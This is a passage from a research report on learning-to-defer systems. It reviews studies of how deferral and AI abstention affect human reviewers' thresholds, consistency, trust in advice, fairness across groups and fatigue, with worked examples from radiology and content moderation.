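That pattern is weaker support than it seems, because it could arise even if people paid no attention to runs. In the mostly smooth pool, "smooth" answers were right about 98% of the time and "non-smooth" answers only about 20%. Long runs there consist mostly of "smooth" answers, so the change that ends one is usually to "non-smooth", and usually wrong. If people judged every galaxy independently, the accuracy of their changes would still fall from about 59% after a single answer to about 39% after a run of five. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. Their statistical model allowed for differences between images, which may remove some of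 this problem but probably not all of it.

There is stronger evidence for the shift in threshold itself, which has also been found outside exams. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rare, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. The researchers named this prevalence-induced concept change. Like the people who sorted galaxies, the participants received no feedback.

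### What feedback changes

Someone who answers "not blue" nine times out of ten may conclude either that blue dots are rare or that she is too strict about what counts as blue. Once feedback shows that most of her "not blue" answers were correct, she knows that blue dots are rare and has good reason to require more evidence before answering "blue".

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, supports this account. People in these studies searched for targets that were either rare or present about half the time. They were more reluctant to report rare targets, but their ability to distinguish targets did not change reliably. The reluctance was considerably greater when people learned after each answer whether it was right. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of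 publication bias, so the true average effect may be smaller. Most of the rare targets appeared between 2% and 5% of the time. The pools in the hospital and pneumothorax examples, at 20% and 15.5%, fall in a range that few studies covered.

*How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study with images of skin lesions, also found that the effect depended on feedback. People became more cautious about rare lesions when they got feedback and, if anything, slightly less cautious when they did not.

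Professional training does not seem to remove the effect. Lyu and colleagues showed images of white blood cells to 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, who had to pick out blast cells, abnormal cells that often indicate leukaemia. Blast cells made up half of the first 120 images in each block and a fifth of the next 240. With feedback, both groups became more cautious once blast cells were rarer, but the professionals' thresholds moved less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed significantly.

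Novices who had finished a block with feedback also carried their cautious threshold into the next block, where blast cells were again common but there was no feedback. They were still just as cautious after 120 images. Similarly, a clinician who moves from an ordinary caseload to a deferred pool may keep using the threshold that suited her old work if nobody tells her how her decisions turn out.

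If the reviewer kept the same threshold, that would support the unchanged-reviewer assumption, since her error rates would match those in the stored labels. But the threshold might be wrong for the new pool, because when tumours are twice as common, the same amount of suspicion should lead to a flag more often.

### Radiologists reading a cancer-rich list

The closest test with trained reviewers is *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024). Three breast radiologists read 758 mammograms without being told that half came from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Other radiologists had already read the same mammograms during ordinary screening, where well under 1% of women have cancer. In both settings, two radiologists read each mammogram, and suspicious ones went to a discussion.

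| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Cancer-rich list | 81% | 67% |
| Cancer-rich list with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and unconsciously began to flag more cases. The prevalence effect predicts a shift in this direction, which is the opposite of what happened with the galaxies. But the study describes no feedback on individual cases, so feedback can't be the whole explanation.

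The readers' expectations probably mattered too. A breast radiologist knows that cancer is rare in screening, and she can recognise an obvious tumour even if nobody confirms it. After seeing several in an hour, she can be fairly sure that the list is unusual. The people who sorted galaxies had no usual proportion to compare with. They were wrong about a quarter of the time even in the balanced pool, so they could easily have mistaken a long run of "smooth" answers for their own error.

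Lyu and colleagues cite another experiment, in which Littlefair and colleagues gave three groups of radiologists the same chest X-rays but different information about how common disease was. The radiologists' sensitivity did not change significantly, but their specificity fell. Beliefs about the mix of cases can therefore change decisions even when the images stay the same.

A lower threshold can't account for all of the difference in the breast study. If only the threshold had moved, finding 81% of the cancers instead of 61% should have reduced the share of healthy women cleared from 98% to about 94%. It fell to 67%. The study's radiologists had no earlier mammograms, biopsy history or reported symptoms, and a false alarm had no consequences for a patient. They were also different people from the original readers. Any of these differences could have added false alarms, so the study probably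 overstates the effect of the mix alone.

The last row of the table comes from a second reading, six weeks later, in which the radiologists could see an AI system's scores and marks. The system had not been tuned to a cancer-rich list, and the researchers used a cut-off that matched an average radiologist in ordinary screening. Its advice moved the radiologists' decisions back towards that standard. They cleared many more healthy women but found a net 23 fewer cancers. A hospital that shows reviewers predictions on deferred cases would therefore be changing both the mix of cases they see and the advice they get, and these two changes could push their decisions in opposite directions.

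### Which way would the hospital's clinician move?

If the clinician gets prompt and reliable feedback, she will probably adjust to the actual mix of cases and flag more readily, because tumours are twice as common in the deferred pool as in her usual work. The change should be modest, because Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts where the difference in prevalence was larger, and a rise from 10% to 20% is small compared with one from under 1% to 50%.

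In the original example, she misses 8 of the 40 tumours and wrongly flags 24 of the 160 healthy patients. Suppose her threshold for flagging a scan falls a little, but she can tell the scans apart just as well as before. She might then miss 6 tumours and wrongly flag 32 patients. Her accuracy would drop from 84% to 81%, but she would find two more tumours, and many hospitals would welcome that exchange.

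The galaxy result suggests the opposite. People had a lower threshold for giving the rare answer when it was rarer, so a clinician who responded like them would become slightly less ready to flag tumours as they became more common. I expect this mainly of inexperienced reviewers who don't know the usual mix, which may describe content moderators and annotators in their first weeks better than radiologists.

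Feedback in practice also differs greatly from feedback in these experiments. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, points out that immediate feedback would be impossible in real screening. If someone already knew the correct answer, there would be no need for the screener. A clinician may learn a biopsy result weeks later, and usually only for patients she flagged. She would then hear about her false alarms much more often than her misses, which could make her cautious about flagging patients even in a pool with many tumours. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback given after a whole block of answers, but all their evidence on this came from a single publication.

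### When the model defers some groups more than others

Deferred cases can differ from the full caseload in patient demographics as well as medical conditions. Models tend to be less certain about groups that are scarce in their training data, so a rule based on confidence will defer members of those groups more often.

Fairness was one of the original aims of learning to defer. Madras and colleagues wanted the model to account for biases in the person who decides the deferred cases. But Jones and colleagues reported in 2021 that abstention can widen the accuracy gap between groups, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that it may even lower accuracy for the group that already fares worst.

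Abstention is meant to remove errors, but it can lower a model's accuracy on a group when the model's confidence is a poor guide to its errors there. In an invented example, a model decides 100 cases from a small group and gets 60 right. It is unsure about 40 cases and gets 30 of them right. It is confident about the other 60 and also gets 30 right. If it defers the 40 unsure cases, its accuracy on the cases it still decides falls from 60% to 50%, because most of the answers removed were correct.

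Unequal deferral rates between groups do not prove unfairness. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how students will do on mathematics questions, set to abstain on 20% of predictions. Abstention rates for female students, male students and those of unspecified gender all fell between 19% and 22%. But rates were higher for older students, at 22–29% in school years 9 to 11 compared with 15–18% in years 5 to 8. The paper attributes this difference to older students getting harder questions rather than to unfairness. That is plausible, but to confirm it one would also need to know how accurate the decisions were for each age group after deferral.

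Checks on broad groups can miss problems in smaller ones. A model might defer equally often for men and women, and equally often for young and old patients, but far more often for older women. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises existing methods for this and finds that abstention based on confidence has a disparate impact on small subgroups. It also cites work from 2021 showing that a classifier forced to decide every case can't always satisfy certain fairness criteria, so removing deferral would not guarantee a fairer system.

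All of this concerns the model's side of deferral. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that fairness benchmarks in medical imaging leave out deferral and collaboration with people. These benchmarks can't show whether reviewers treat a group differently after seeing mostly doubtful cases from it.

Even when a reviewer treats all patients alike, the mix of deferred cases can add more errors for one group than for another if the model defers that group's scans more often. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 patients belong to a small group, and the model defers 40 of their scans and 160 of the other 900. The clinician then decides 40% of the small group's scans and about 18% of the rest. If the mix raises her error rate on deferred scans by 5 percentage points in both groups, it adds 2 errors per 100 patients in the small group but only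 about 0.9 per 100 among everyone else.

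## Do reviewers respond to abstention consistently?

Suppose two clinicians share the hospital's 200 deferred scans. They may disagree about a scan, and either may judge the same scan differently a month later. If the hospital uses selective advice, seeing the model abstain on some scans may also make a clinician more or less willing to follow its advice on the others.

Reviewers can be consistent in one of these senses but not in the others. For example, if every clinician took "the model defers to you" to mean "no tumour", they would agree closely with one another but miss many tumours.

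### Agreement with colleagues and with oneself

Error rates alone do not show how far reviewers agree. Suppose each of the two clinicians would miss 8 of the 40 tumours in the deferred pool. If they would miss the same 8, having both read every scan gains nothing. If their misses are unrelated, both would miss only 1 or 2 of the same tumours (8 × 8 ÷ 40 = 1.6), and a second reading would catch more than 6 of the 8 missed in the first. Disagreement is therefore useful to a hospital that can afford two readers, but with a single reader it makes a patient's result depend on who was on duty. *(De)Noise* (2024) notes that research on fairness in organisations treats consistent decisions as part of a fair procedure.

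Some disagreement among reviewers is normal even when no model abstains. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), six clinicians graded the urgency of cases from patients monitored at home. Pairs of clinicians gave the same grade to 59.7% of the cases they shared. When each clinician regraded 20 of their own cases, they gave the same grade again 75.8% of the time. Individual rates ranged from 55% to 95%, but 20 cases are too few to rank the clinicians confidently.

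A test of whether reviewers respond consistently to abstention would have to account for how often they change their grades without it. If a clinician changes a quarter of her grades when she sees ordinary cases a second time, then changing a quarter of them on deferred cases is little evidence that deferral affects her consistency. Researchers would need to show her some cases twice with the deferral message and others twice without it, and compare how often her grades change.

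A search of preprints found no study that tests whether a reviewer makes the same decision when shown the same deferred case twice, although medical journals may hold one. Researchers often avoid repeating cases because a reviewer who remembers a case may simply give the same answer again. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), which used deferral models and participants with legal training, showed nobody the same example twice across conditions. Some clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues saw the same patient twice by accident, but they had no AI the first time.

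A reviewer's accuracy may also drift within a session, for instance through fatigue. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) propose a deferral rule that estimates her current reliability from her recent record, instead of making the usual assumption that it is fixed. They tested the rule only on simulated experts.

Agreement between reviewers would be easier to study, because the necessary data probably exist. In the respiratory-failure experiment, an average of roughly 17 clinicians would have seen each patient for whom the tool withheld a score. The clinicians who missed a needed treatment may nearly all have missed it in the same patients, or each may have missed it in different patients. A second opinion would help much more if they missed it in different patients.

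Withholding advice might itself make reviewers agree less. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared radiologists who saw an AI's findings from the start with radiologists who first recorded their own diagnosis. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.55 for the first group and 0.49 for the second. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that shared advice pulls people towards the same answer, and people who get no advice lack that pull. (They would also be spared a shared mistake.)

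How much reviewers agree on deferred cases also depends on the deferral rule. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes a model that abstains when it estimates that experts agree with one another. A hospital using that rule would see much more agreement on deferred cases than one that deferred ambiguous scans, even with the same clinicians.

### Does abstention change how people take later advice?

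The evidence is better on whether an abstention affects how people respond to later advice. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, 455 people recruited online each made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing a retirement fund. For each decision, they picked an option, read the AI's response, and then kept or changed their choice.

The researchers randomly assigned 213 people to get AI advice on all eight decisions. For the other 242, the AI advised on the first two decisions, withheld advice on a random two of the next four, and advised again on the last two. When it withheld advice, the screen showed "No advice available." Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

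The AI's advice was always sound. Every question had two good options, so on the last two decisions the AI could recommend a good option that the participant had not picked. Participants accepted the advice by switching to that option.

| Accepted the advice on the last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who rated themselves expert (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
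| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention raised acceptance by 15.1 percentage points among self-rated experts and lowered it by 5.3 points among everyone else. Across all reviewers, acceptance averaged about 64% with or without abstention, so the average alone would show no effect.

In the main statistical test, the effect of abstention depended on self-rated expertise (p = 0.016 after adjusting for initial confidence, response time and similar factors; p = 0.027 without adjustment). The adjusted effect was about 19 points more positive for self-rated experts than for the others.

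The experiment best supports the conclusion that the two groups responded differently. The rise among experts is borderline on its own. A rough calculation from the published coefficients gives p-values of about 0.07 without the adjustments and 0.04 with them. The fall among non-experts is not significant on its own, so the experiment does not show that abstention discourages less confident people.

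That finding also depends somewhat on who counts as an expert. The researchers used the top 30% of self-ratings, or the nearest cut-off that the scale allowed. At stricter cut-offs the difference between the groups was larger, though the strictest left only about 30 experts. At the two looser cut-offs the difference was not significant. An analysis that used the whole scale instead of a cut-off found a significant but less clear difference (p = 0.032).

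The AI abstained at random, so its abstentions carried no information about the question, but participants had been told that it would advise only when its advice was highly valuable. The results therefore describe how people respond to both being told that advice is selective and experiencing it. Reviewers at a hospital might respond differently if they were not told why the model abstained.

### Self-rated expertise is mostly confidence

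The "experts" were people who agreed strongly with statements such as "I am able to recognize a good financial investment". Nobody checked their qualifications. On the first two decisions, before the AI had abstained, they were right slightly more often on their own than everyone else (79% of the time, compared with 74%). Their average confidence was much higher, at 75 out of 100 compared with 56.

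Wolczynski and colleagues also found that people's accuracy before seeing advice could not explain their different responses to abstention. If this carries over to hospitals, a very confident junior doctor might respond like the experts, and a hesitant consultant like the others.

The researchers expect professionals to respond like their experts, since professionals tend to be confident in their field. That is a reasonable guess, but the study contains no test of it. The nearest evidence from professionals comes from Jabbour and colleagues, whose clinicians used the visible scores about as well when the tool hid some of the others. (They compared clinicians with and without earlier experience of AI, which is different again from expertise in the task.)

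All of this concerns selective advice, not delegation flows that hide the model's predictions.

### Is it tiring to keep weighing advice?

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to the effort of reconciling advice with one's own view. Someone who has already made up her mind must decide whether to give way each time the AI's advice conflicts with her view, and after several conflicts she may stop engaging with the advice. An AI that sometimes abstains creates fewer of these conflicts. People who are unsure of the answer benefit less when the AI abstains, because they still have to solve the problem and now have no help.

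After the last decision, participants rated how demanding it had been to understand the AI and to judge when to rely on it. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts averaged 2.64 when the AI always advised and 2.14 when it sometimes abstained. Other participants averaged 2.81 in both conditions. The effect of abstention differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.024).

A mediation analysis estimated that this burden accounted for 2.3 percentage points of the rise in acceptance among experts (95% interval 0.3 to 6.2). This is about a sixth of the total rise, so even if burden does play this role, most of the effect remains unexplained. The decision may also have influenced the burden ratings, because participants gave them after accepting or rejecting the advice. Those who had just accepted it may have remembered it as easier to deal with.

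Another possible explanation is that the experts who always received advice grew tired of being contradicted. On two of the four decisions where the other AI abstained, their AI recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, even when the participant's own choice was equally good. Participants in that group faced about three disagreements in the first six decisions, compared with about one in the abstention group.

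The researchers looked for signs of this and found none. Among experts who always got advice, those who had encountered more disagreement were no less likely to accept the final recommendations. But there were only 55 of these experts, and the design gave each of them at least two disagreements, so the comparison can't show how they would have behaved after one or none. Adding a third group that got advice on every decision but encountered no more disagreement than the abstention group would have separated the two explanations.

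### A rise, or a decline that did not happen?

To see when the groups diverged, Wolczynski and colleagues looked at experts who had first chosen a poor option, and divided their decisions into those made before and after the two AIs began to behave differently.

| Experts who first chose a poor option | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted advice before that point | 56.7% | 60.6% |
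| Accepted advice after it | 41.4% | 67.2% |

Most of the gap opened because the experts who got advice every time began accepting it less often. The researchers conclude that abstention kept experts willing to listen but did not make them more willing. They connect this with earlier field studies in which radiologists and other clinicians gradually stopped paying attention to computer advice.

The gap after the split is significant (p = 0.013). The evidence for a change over time is weaker, because the analysis is based on 182 answers. The decline in the always-advised group has a p-value of 0.082, and a direct comparison of the two groups' changes has a p-value of about 0.13. In a larger analysis that included the non-experts, the change over time did depend on both abstention and self-rated expertise (p = 0.022). The session lasted about fifteen minutes, so the experiment can't show whether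 the effect grows or fades over months of work.

### Accepting advice and deciding well

In this experiment, accepting advice could never make an answer worse, because the advice was always sound. A real model will sometimes give wrong advice. Suppose abstention elsewhere makes a clinician switch to the model's answer on 15 more scans where the two disagree. On a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. If the model is right on 80% of those 15 scans, she gains 12 correct answers and loses 3. If it is right on 40%, she gains 6 and loses 9. Greater acceptance helps only when the model is right in more than half of such disagreements, and a model that is very accurate overall can still be right in less than half of its disagreements with a good clinician.

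The final answers give some idea of whether people decided better.

| Share of final answers that were right | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, decisions 3 to 6 | 85% | 82% |
| Experts, decisions 7 and 8 | 78% | 87% |
| Everyone else, decisions 3 to 6 | 93% | 84% |
| Everyone else, decisions 7 and 8 | 90% | 85% |

On the last two decisions, abstention had a more favourable effect on the experts' accuracy than on the others' (p = 0.036). Wolczynski and colleagues call this result exploratory. Part of the raw gap between the two groups of experts existed before the advice appeared, when 71% of first answers were right in the abstention group and 65% in the other.

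Over the earlier decisions, 3 to 8, the experts averaged about 5.0 right answers out of 6 with either AI, so their later gain roughly made up for the advice they had missed. Everyone else averaged 5.5 with constant advice and 5.1 with abstention. That difference overstates the harm from a sensible abstention rule, which would mostly withhold bad advice. The study had its AI withhold good advice to separate people's reaction to abstention from any improvement in the advice.

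### Can people learn what an abstention means?

Reviewers might become more consistent with practice, if they learn what an abstention implies. Nobody seems to have tested this, but there is related evidence on confidence scores. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was more common on a screen. The two colours were equally common, so participants could go only by the AI's stated confidence. They made 50 judgements and learned after each one whether they had been right.

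The AI was right half the time for everyone, but its confidence related to its accuracy in four different ways.

| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 | Correct judgements, last 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People adjusted quickly to an AI that overstated or understated its confidence. Many had trouble when the scale was reversed, so that higher confidence meant the AI was less likely to be right. In that condition, 44% of people got 60% or fewer of their last 20 judgements right, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

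Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model:

log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much she relies on its stated confidence. After each answer, both shift in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. People began with both at around 0.6. Someone with these values who sees a stated confidence of 80% believes the AI has an 81% chance of being right. If it is wrong, the surprise is 0.81. The researchers estimated a learning rate of 0.46 for errors by the overconfident AI, so b drops by 0.46 × 0.81, or 0.37. Even if w stayed the same, she would give the AI a 74% chance of being right the next time it stated 80% confidence.

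By the end, the average w of the people who never mastered the reversed scale had fallen to about zero. They had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not begun to treat it as a bad one. That is mildly encouraging for abstention, because if clinicians do take a missing score to mean "no disease", as Jabbour and colleagues suspected, they would only have to stop drawing conclusions from it.

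But a clinician can't learn from surprising outcomes she never sees, and she may get biopsy results only for the patients she flagged. Even with a prompt diagnosis, she would not know whether the hidden prediction was right unless the hospital showed her the prediction afterwards.

People are much less likely to notice that an AI's stated confidence is wrong when they get no feedback. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had participants identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. When the AI's stated confidence averaged 80%, only 26% of people recognised that it was too high, and when it averaged 60%, only 29% recognised that it was too low. In a second experiment, about three quarters recognised the mismatch after being told about it and given feedback on every answer. They also came to trust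 the AI's predictions less, although its accuracy was the same, and rejected more of its correct advice. Their results did not significantly improve. If a hospital explained its model's limits in detail, reviewers could likewise come to trust the model less and reject more of the correct advice it still gives.

Even without feedback, people can learn from how often an adviser agrees with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) found that people could tell better advisers from worse ones this way, as long as the adviser's errors were unrelated to their own. They propose that disagreement counts most against an adviser when people feel sure of their own answer.

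A reviewer can't agree or disagree with an abstention, so she learns nothing from it in this way. But abstentions do change how the rest of the advice looks. In the earlier example with 800 easy and 200 hard cases, the model was right on 96% of the easy cases and 66% of the hard ones, while people were right on 90% and 80%. If their errors are unrelated within each group, a reviewer who saw every prediction would agree with the model about 81% of the time. If the model abstained on the hard cases, she would agree with 87% of the predictions she saw. She would probably trust the model more, and this would be justified because the advice she saw would be more accurate. The finance experiment could not produce this effect because its AI withheld advice at random.

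The hospital could also tell reviewers why the model abstained, but they may interpret the explanation in different ways. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes a research assistant for development policy that says when it lacks the evidence to answer a question and briefly explains why. In interviews, some users took "I don't know" as useful information about gaps in the research. Others took it as a cue to rephrase the question. Two saw it as a limitation of the system, and one of them said he would use Google. These users were asking questions rather than deciding deferred cases, but their reactions show that people can interpret the same message differently.

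Access to the system's reasoning seems to help people see its silence as deliberate. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), 16 people used an assistant that decides when to step in, and could then inspect its stated reasons for staying silent. All of them said this helped them understand how it made its decisions, with an average rating of 6.4 out of 7. One participant could explain why the assistant had stayed silent, but would still have liked it to confirm that they were in the right place.

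## What do workload and fatigue do to decisions on deferred cases?

With the delegation flow in place, the hospital's clinician reads 200 scans instead of 1,000. Her caseload falls by 80%, but her reading time falls by less because the model handles the scans that are quick to read. Suppose an easy scan takes 2 minutes and a hard one takes 6 (both figures are invented).

| | All scans | Deferred scans only | Reduction |
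| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scans | 1,000 | 200 | 80% |
| Reading time | 2,800 minutes | 1,200 minutes | 57% |
| Hard scans | 200 | 200 | 0% |

If it is mainly the hard scans that tire her, the flow saves a good deal of time and very little effort.

The effect on her working day depends on what the hospital does with the time it saves. In eight hours she could read about 171 ordinary scans, of which 34 would be hard. If the hospital fills the same eight hours with deferred scans, she reads only 80, but all of them are hard. If it cuts its readers in proportion to the number of scans, from five to one, the one who stays has 1,200 minutes of reading where each of the five had 560. (Workload savings in mammography raise the same question of whether they count readings or hours.)

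Trained readers seem to get worse as they work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists at mammography workshops, whose specificity was 83% early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. Fatigue doesn't explain every change in decisions over a long session, though. The test-taker's effect, which Pesenti and colleagues used to explain their galaxy result, did not grow as people spent longer on the task. No one seems to have measured how people tire when they review only deferred cases, so researchers who want a deferral rule to account for fatigue have had to simulate it.

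### A rule that counts the cases already handled

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, replace the usual fixed person with one whose accuracy depends on how many cases the model has already passed on. Accuracy first rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy after n cases = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (n − m)))

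Here m is the number of deferred cases after which accuracy has fallen halfway from its peak to its floor, and k sets how steep the fall is. Only deferred cases count, and the count returns to zero at the start of each new session, as if the person had slept. In one of their example curves, for a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 5 deferred cases, and then falls to 85% after about 38 and 73% after 60.

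Deferring a case can also lower the person's accuracy on later cases, which the comparison of error rates leaves out. Suppose the person has a 90% chance of being right on the current image and the model has 85%. Under Mozannar and Sontag's rule, the model would defer. But if one more case lowers the person's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on each of the 30 cases she will get later, deferring adds an expected 0.05 correct answers now and loses 0.09 later, so the model should classify the image itself.

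Working out that trade-off for every image and level of fatigue would be laborious, so Zhang and colleagues trained a network by trial and error on simulated sessions. The network receives the image and the number of cases handled. Training rewards it for each correct final answer, whether it comes from the model or the reviewer, and penalises it when the deferral rate leaves a set range.

The researchers compared it with four earlier methods. Their measure is roughly the team's average accuracy over all deferral rates from 0% to 100%, shown here for a set of photographs in 100 categories.

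| Simulated person | Best earlier method | Fatigue-aware rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardly tires | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Tires at a normal rate | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Tires rapidly | 67.4 | 72.4 |

In these tests, the training sessions used the same fatigue curve as the final test. Across four image sets, with curves drawn at random from a wide range, the gain over the best earlier method was 0.9 to 3.0 points.

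The people in these experiments were simulated. They were as likely to err on a clear image as on an unclear one, and every image tired them equally, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This limitation is serious for the hospital, because a clinician modeled this way would be less tired after a day of 80 deferred scans than after a day of 171 ordinary ones, although both days fill eight hours and the first contains more than twice as many hard decisions.

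In a test that the paper describes as a real-world human study, a simulated person classified images of colon tissue. The simulated person's fatigue curve comes from a 1997 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms that no model had deferred, and their rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings.

### A rule that follows the reviewer through the session

Mou and colleagues make the person's accuracy depend on time instead of on the number of deferrals. The same scan may go to the clinician in the morning but stay with the model in the afternoon, once her accuracy has fallen below the model's. Tracking the time helps only if she is more accurate than the model for part of the day and less accurate for the rest.

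They built two versions. One learns a separate deferral setting for each position in the session. The other has a memory that it updates based on whether the person got the deferred cases right. To test both versions, the researchers looked for people whose accuracy changed among 2,571 online workers who had each labelled 200 small photographs. Only 18 were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half than in the first. The researchers then simulated three people, each following the accuracy curve of one of these 18 workers. The last column below gives the results for the version with separate settings.

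| Worker's pattern | Team accuracy, time ignored | Team accuracy, time-aware rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly perfect for 120 images, then a collapse | 90.4% | 93.8% |
| A lapse halfway, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Decline in the second half, then partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.9% |

The version with a memory did about equally well. When the researchers withheld all feedback on the person's answers, its gain shrank by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from having learned the curve in advance. This result may not carry over to clinicians, because the simulated person followed the same curve in training and testing, while a clinician's curve may change from day to day, for example after a bad night's sleep. Feedback mattered more when the researchers added a drop in accuracy that was not in the training data.

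Mou and colleagues also replayed the three workers' actual answers and found similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although chance could explain the last. This is the closest either project comes to a test on people, but the workers had labelled every photograph with no model involved, so the replay still relies on the unchanged-reviewer assumption. It also assumes that fatigue depends on time, so sending a worker fewer cases does not keep her from tiring. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, only a smaller caseload prevents fatigue.

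For a test on chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues took the shape of the decline from a study of 117,402 reports by junior radiologists, which had measured how closely each report matched the version that a senior colleague approved. When they adjusted this curve to a realistic range of accuracy, the changes were too small to affect which cases the rule would defer. They therefore ran what they call a stress test, exaggerating the changes until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. With that curve, the time-aware rule raised the team's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84. (AUROC is the chance that a random patient with a finding gets a higher score than a random patient without it.) I infer from the need to exaggerate that ordinary tiredness over a working week may be too mild for a rule of this kind to help much in radiology.

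The method also has drawbacks that the accuracy figures don't measure. A hospital that records when each clinician is right could use the records to monitor its staff, so the researchers recommend using them only for deferral decisions. If a rule stops deferring cases to a tired clinician, the hospital no longer collects the answers that would show she had recovered.

### When more cases arrive than people can review

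This report has so far assumed that someone is always free to review a deferred case. That may not hold in content moderation, where reviewers are few relative to the number of posts. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023, when it had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million posts per reviewer.

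In their account, a model first keeps or removes each post and may also place it in a queue, where a reviewer can reverse the decision. A wrong decision does damage while the post waits. Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds to choose which posts to queue, like the hospital's 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose that on a normal day 900 posts fall between the thresholds and reviewers can handle 1,000. If a major news event brings 1,800 such posts a day, the queue grows by 800 a day, and reviewers may reach a harmful post only after most of its audience has seen it. On a quiet day with 400, reviewers have time for 600 more, but the fixed thresholds still leave all other posts to the model.

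Lykouris and Weng propose to compare what a review would gain with the length of the queue. The system sends a post to reviewers when

weight × expected loss per hour from the model's decision × hours the post stays in view > number of similar posts waiting

In an invented example, 30% of posts of a certain kind do 10 units of harm an hour, and the other 70% are worth 2 units an hour to their readers. Keeping such a post has an expected loss of 3 units an hour and removing it 1.4, so the model decides to remove it. Over 24 hours, the expected loss from removal is about 34 units. With a weight of 0.5, the post joins the queue if 16 or fewer similar posts are waiting. Otherwise, the model's decision stands.

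The rule also accounts for how much harm varies among posts of the same kind, which a threshold on average harm does not. If a few posts of a mostly harmless kind are extremely harmful, reviewing that kind can prevent more damage than reviewing posts that are all slightly objectionable.

Lykouris and Weng prove a limit on how much worse their rule can do than an ideal rule with the same number of reviewers. The limit grows with the square root of the time that posts stay in view, so it doubles when that time quadruples. Using only the model or only reviewers, the shortfall can grow in direct proportion to that time.

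The queue also determines what the model learns, because only reviewed posts get a label from a person. If the model wrongly gives a high score to nearly every post with a certain slang word, it removes those posts without review and never gets the labels that would correct the mistake. Lykouris and Weng therefore let the system send some posts to the front of the queue just because their labels would improve later decisions. The system holds at most one such post at a time, to limit how much of the reviewers' time goes to learning.

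Their model assumes that reviewers are always right, however many posts they have seen. If fatigue causes errors, they would do more damage in this kind of system than in the simulations above, because a tired reviewer's wrong answer would both decide the outcome for the post and enter the training data.

### Asking a person about part of a decision

An organisation can also save effort by asking people about only the parts of a case where their judgement helps most. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) tried this on about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model rated each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence. The researchers then replaced some of these ratings with a human reviewer's and used the combined set to predict the paper's average overall score.

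In the simplest version of their method, the value of asking about one aspect is

(weight of the aspect in the overall score)² × (variance in human ratings that the AI's ratings do not predict)

If originality and clarity both have a weight of 2, but the unpredicted variance is 0.04 for originality and 0.0025 for clarity, then asking about originality is worth 0.16 and asking about clarity is worth 0.01. Clarity is worth less because the AI's ratings already predict most of what a person would say about it. Asking about an aspect on which people and the AI often differ may also be worth little if that aspect hardly affects the overall score. In the experiment, choosing the aspects with the most disagreement did worse than using estimates of the value of asking about each one.

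GPT-5-mini was off by 1.9 points on average when asked directly for an overall score. Predicting the score from its ten ratings reduced the error to about 0.7, and adding one well-chosen human rating reduced it to less than 0.55. With two or three human ratings, predictions based on the two GPT models were about as accurate as those based on all ten human ratings. Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings were less accurate, and predictions based on them needed four or five human ratings. Under the best rules, humans rated the same aspects of every paper, because there was too little data to learn which aspects to choose for each one.

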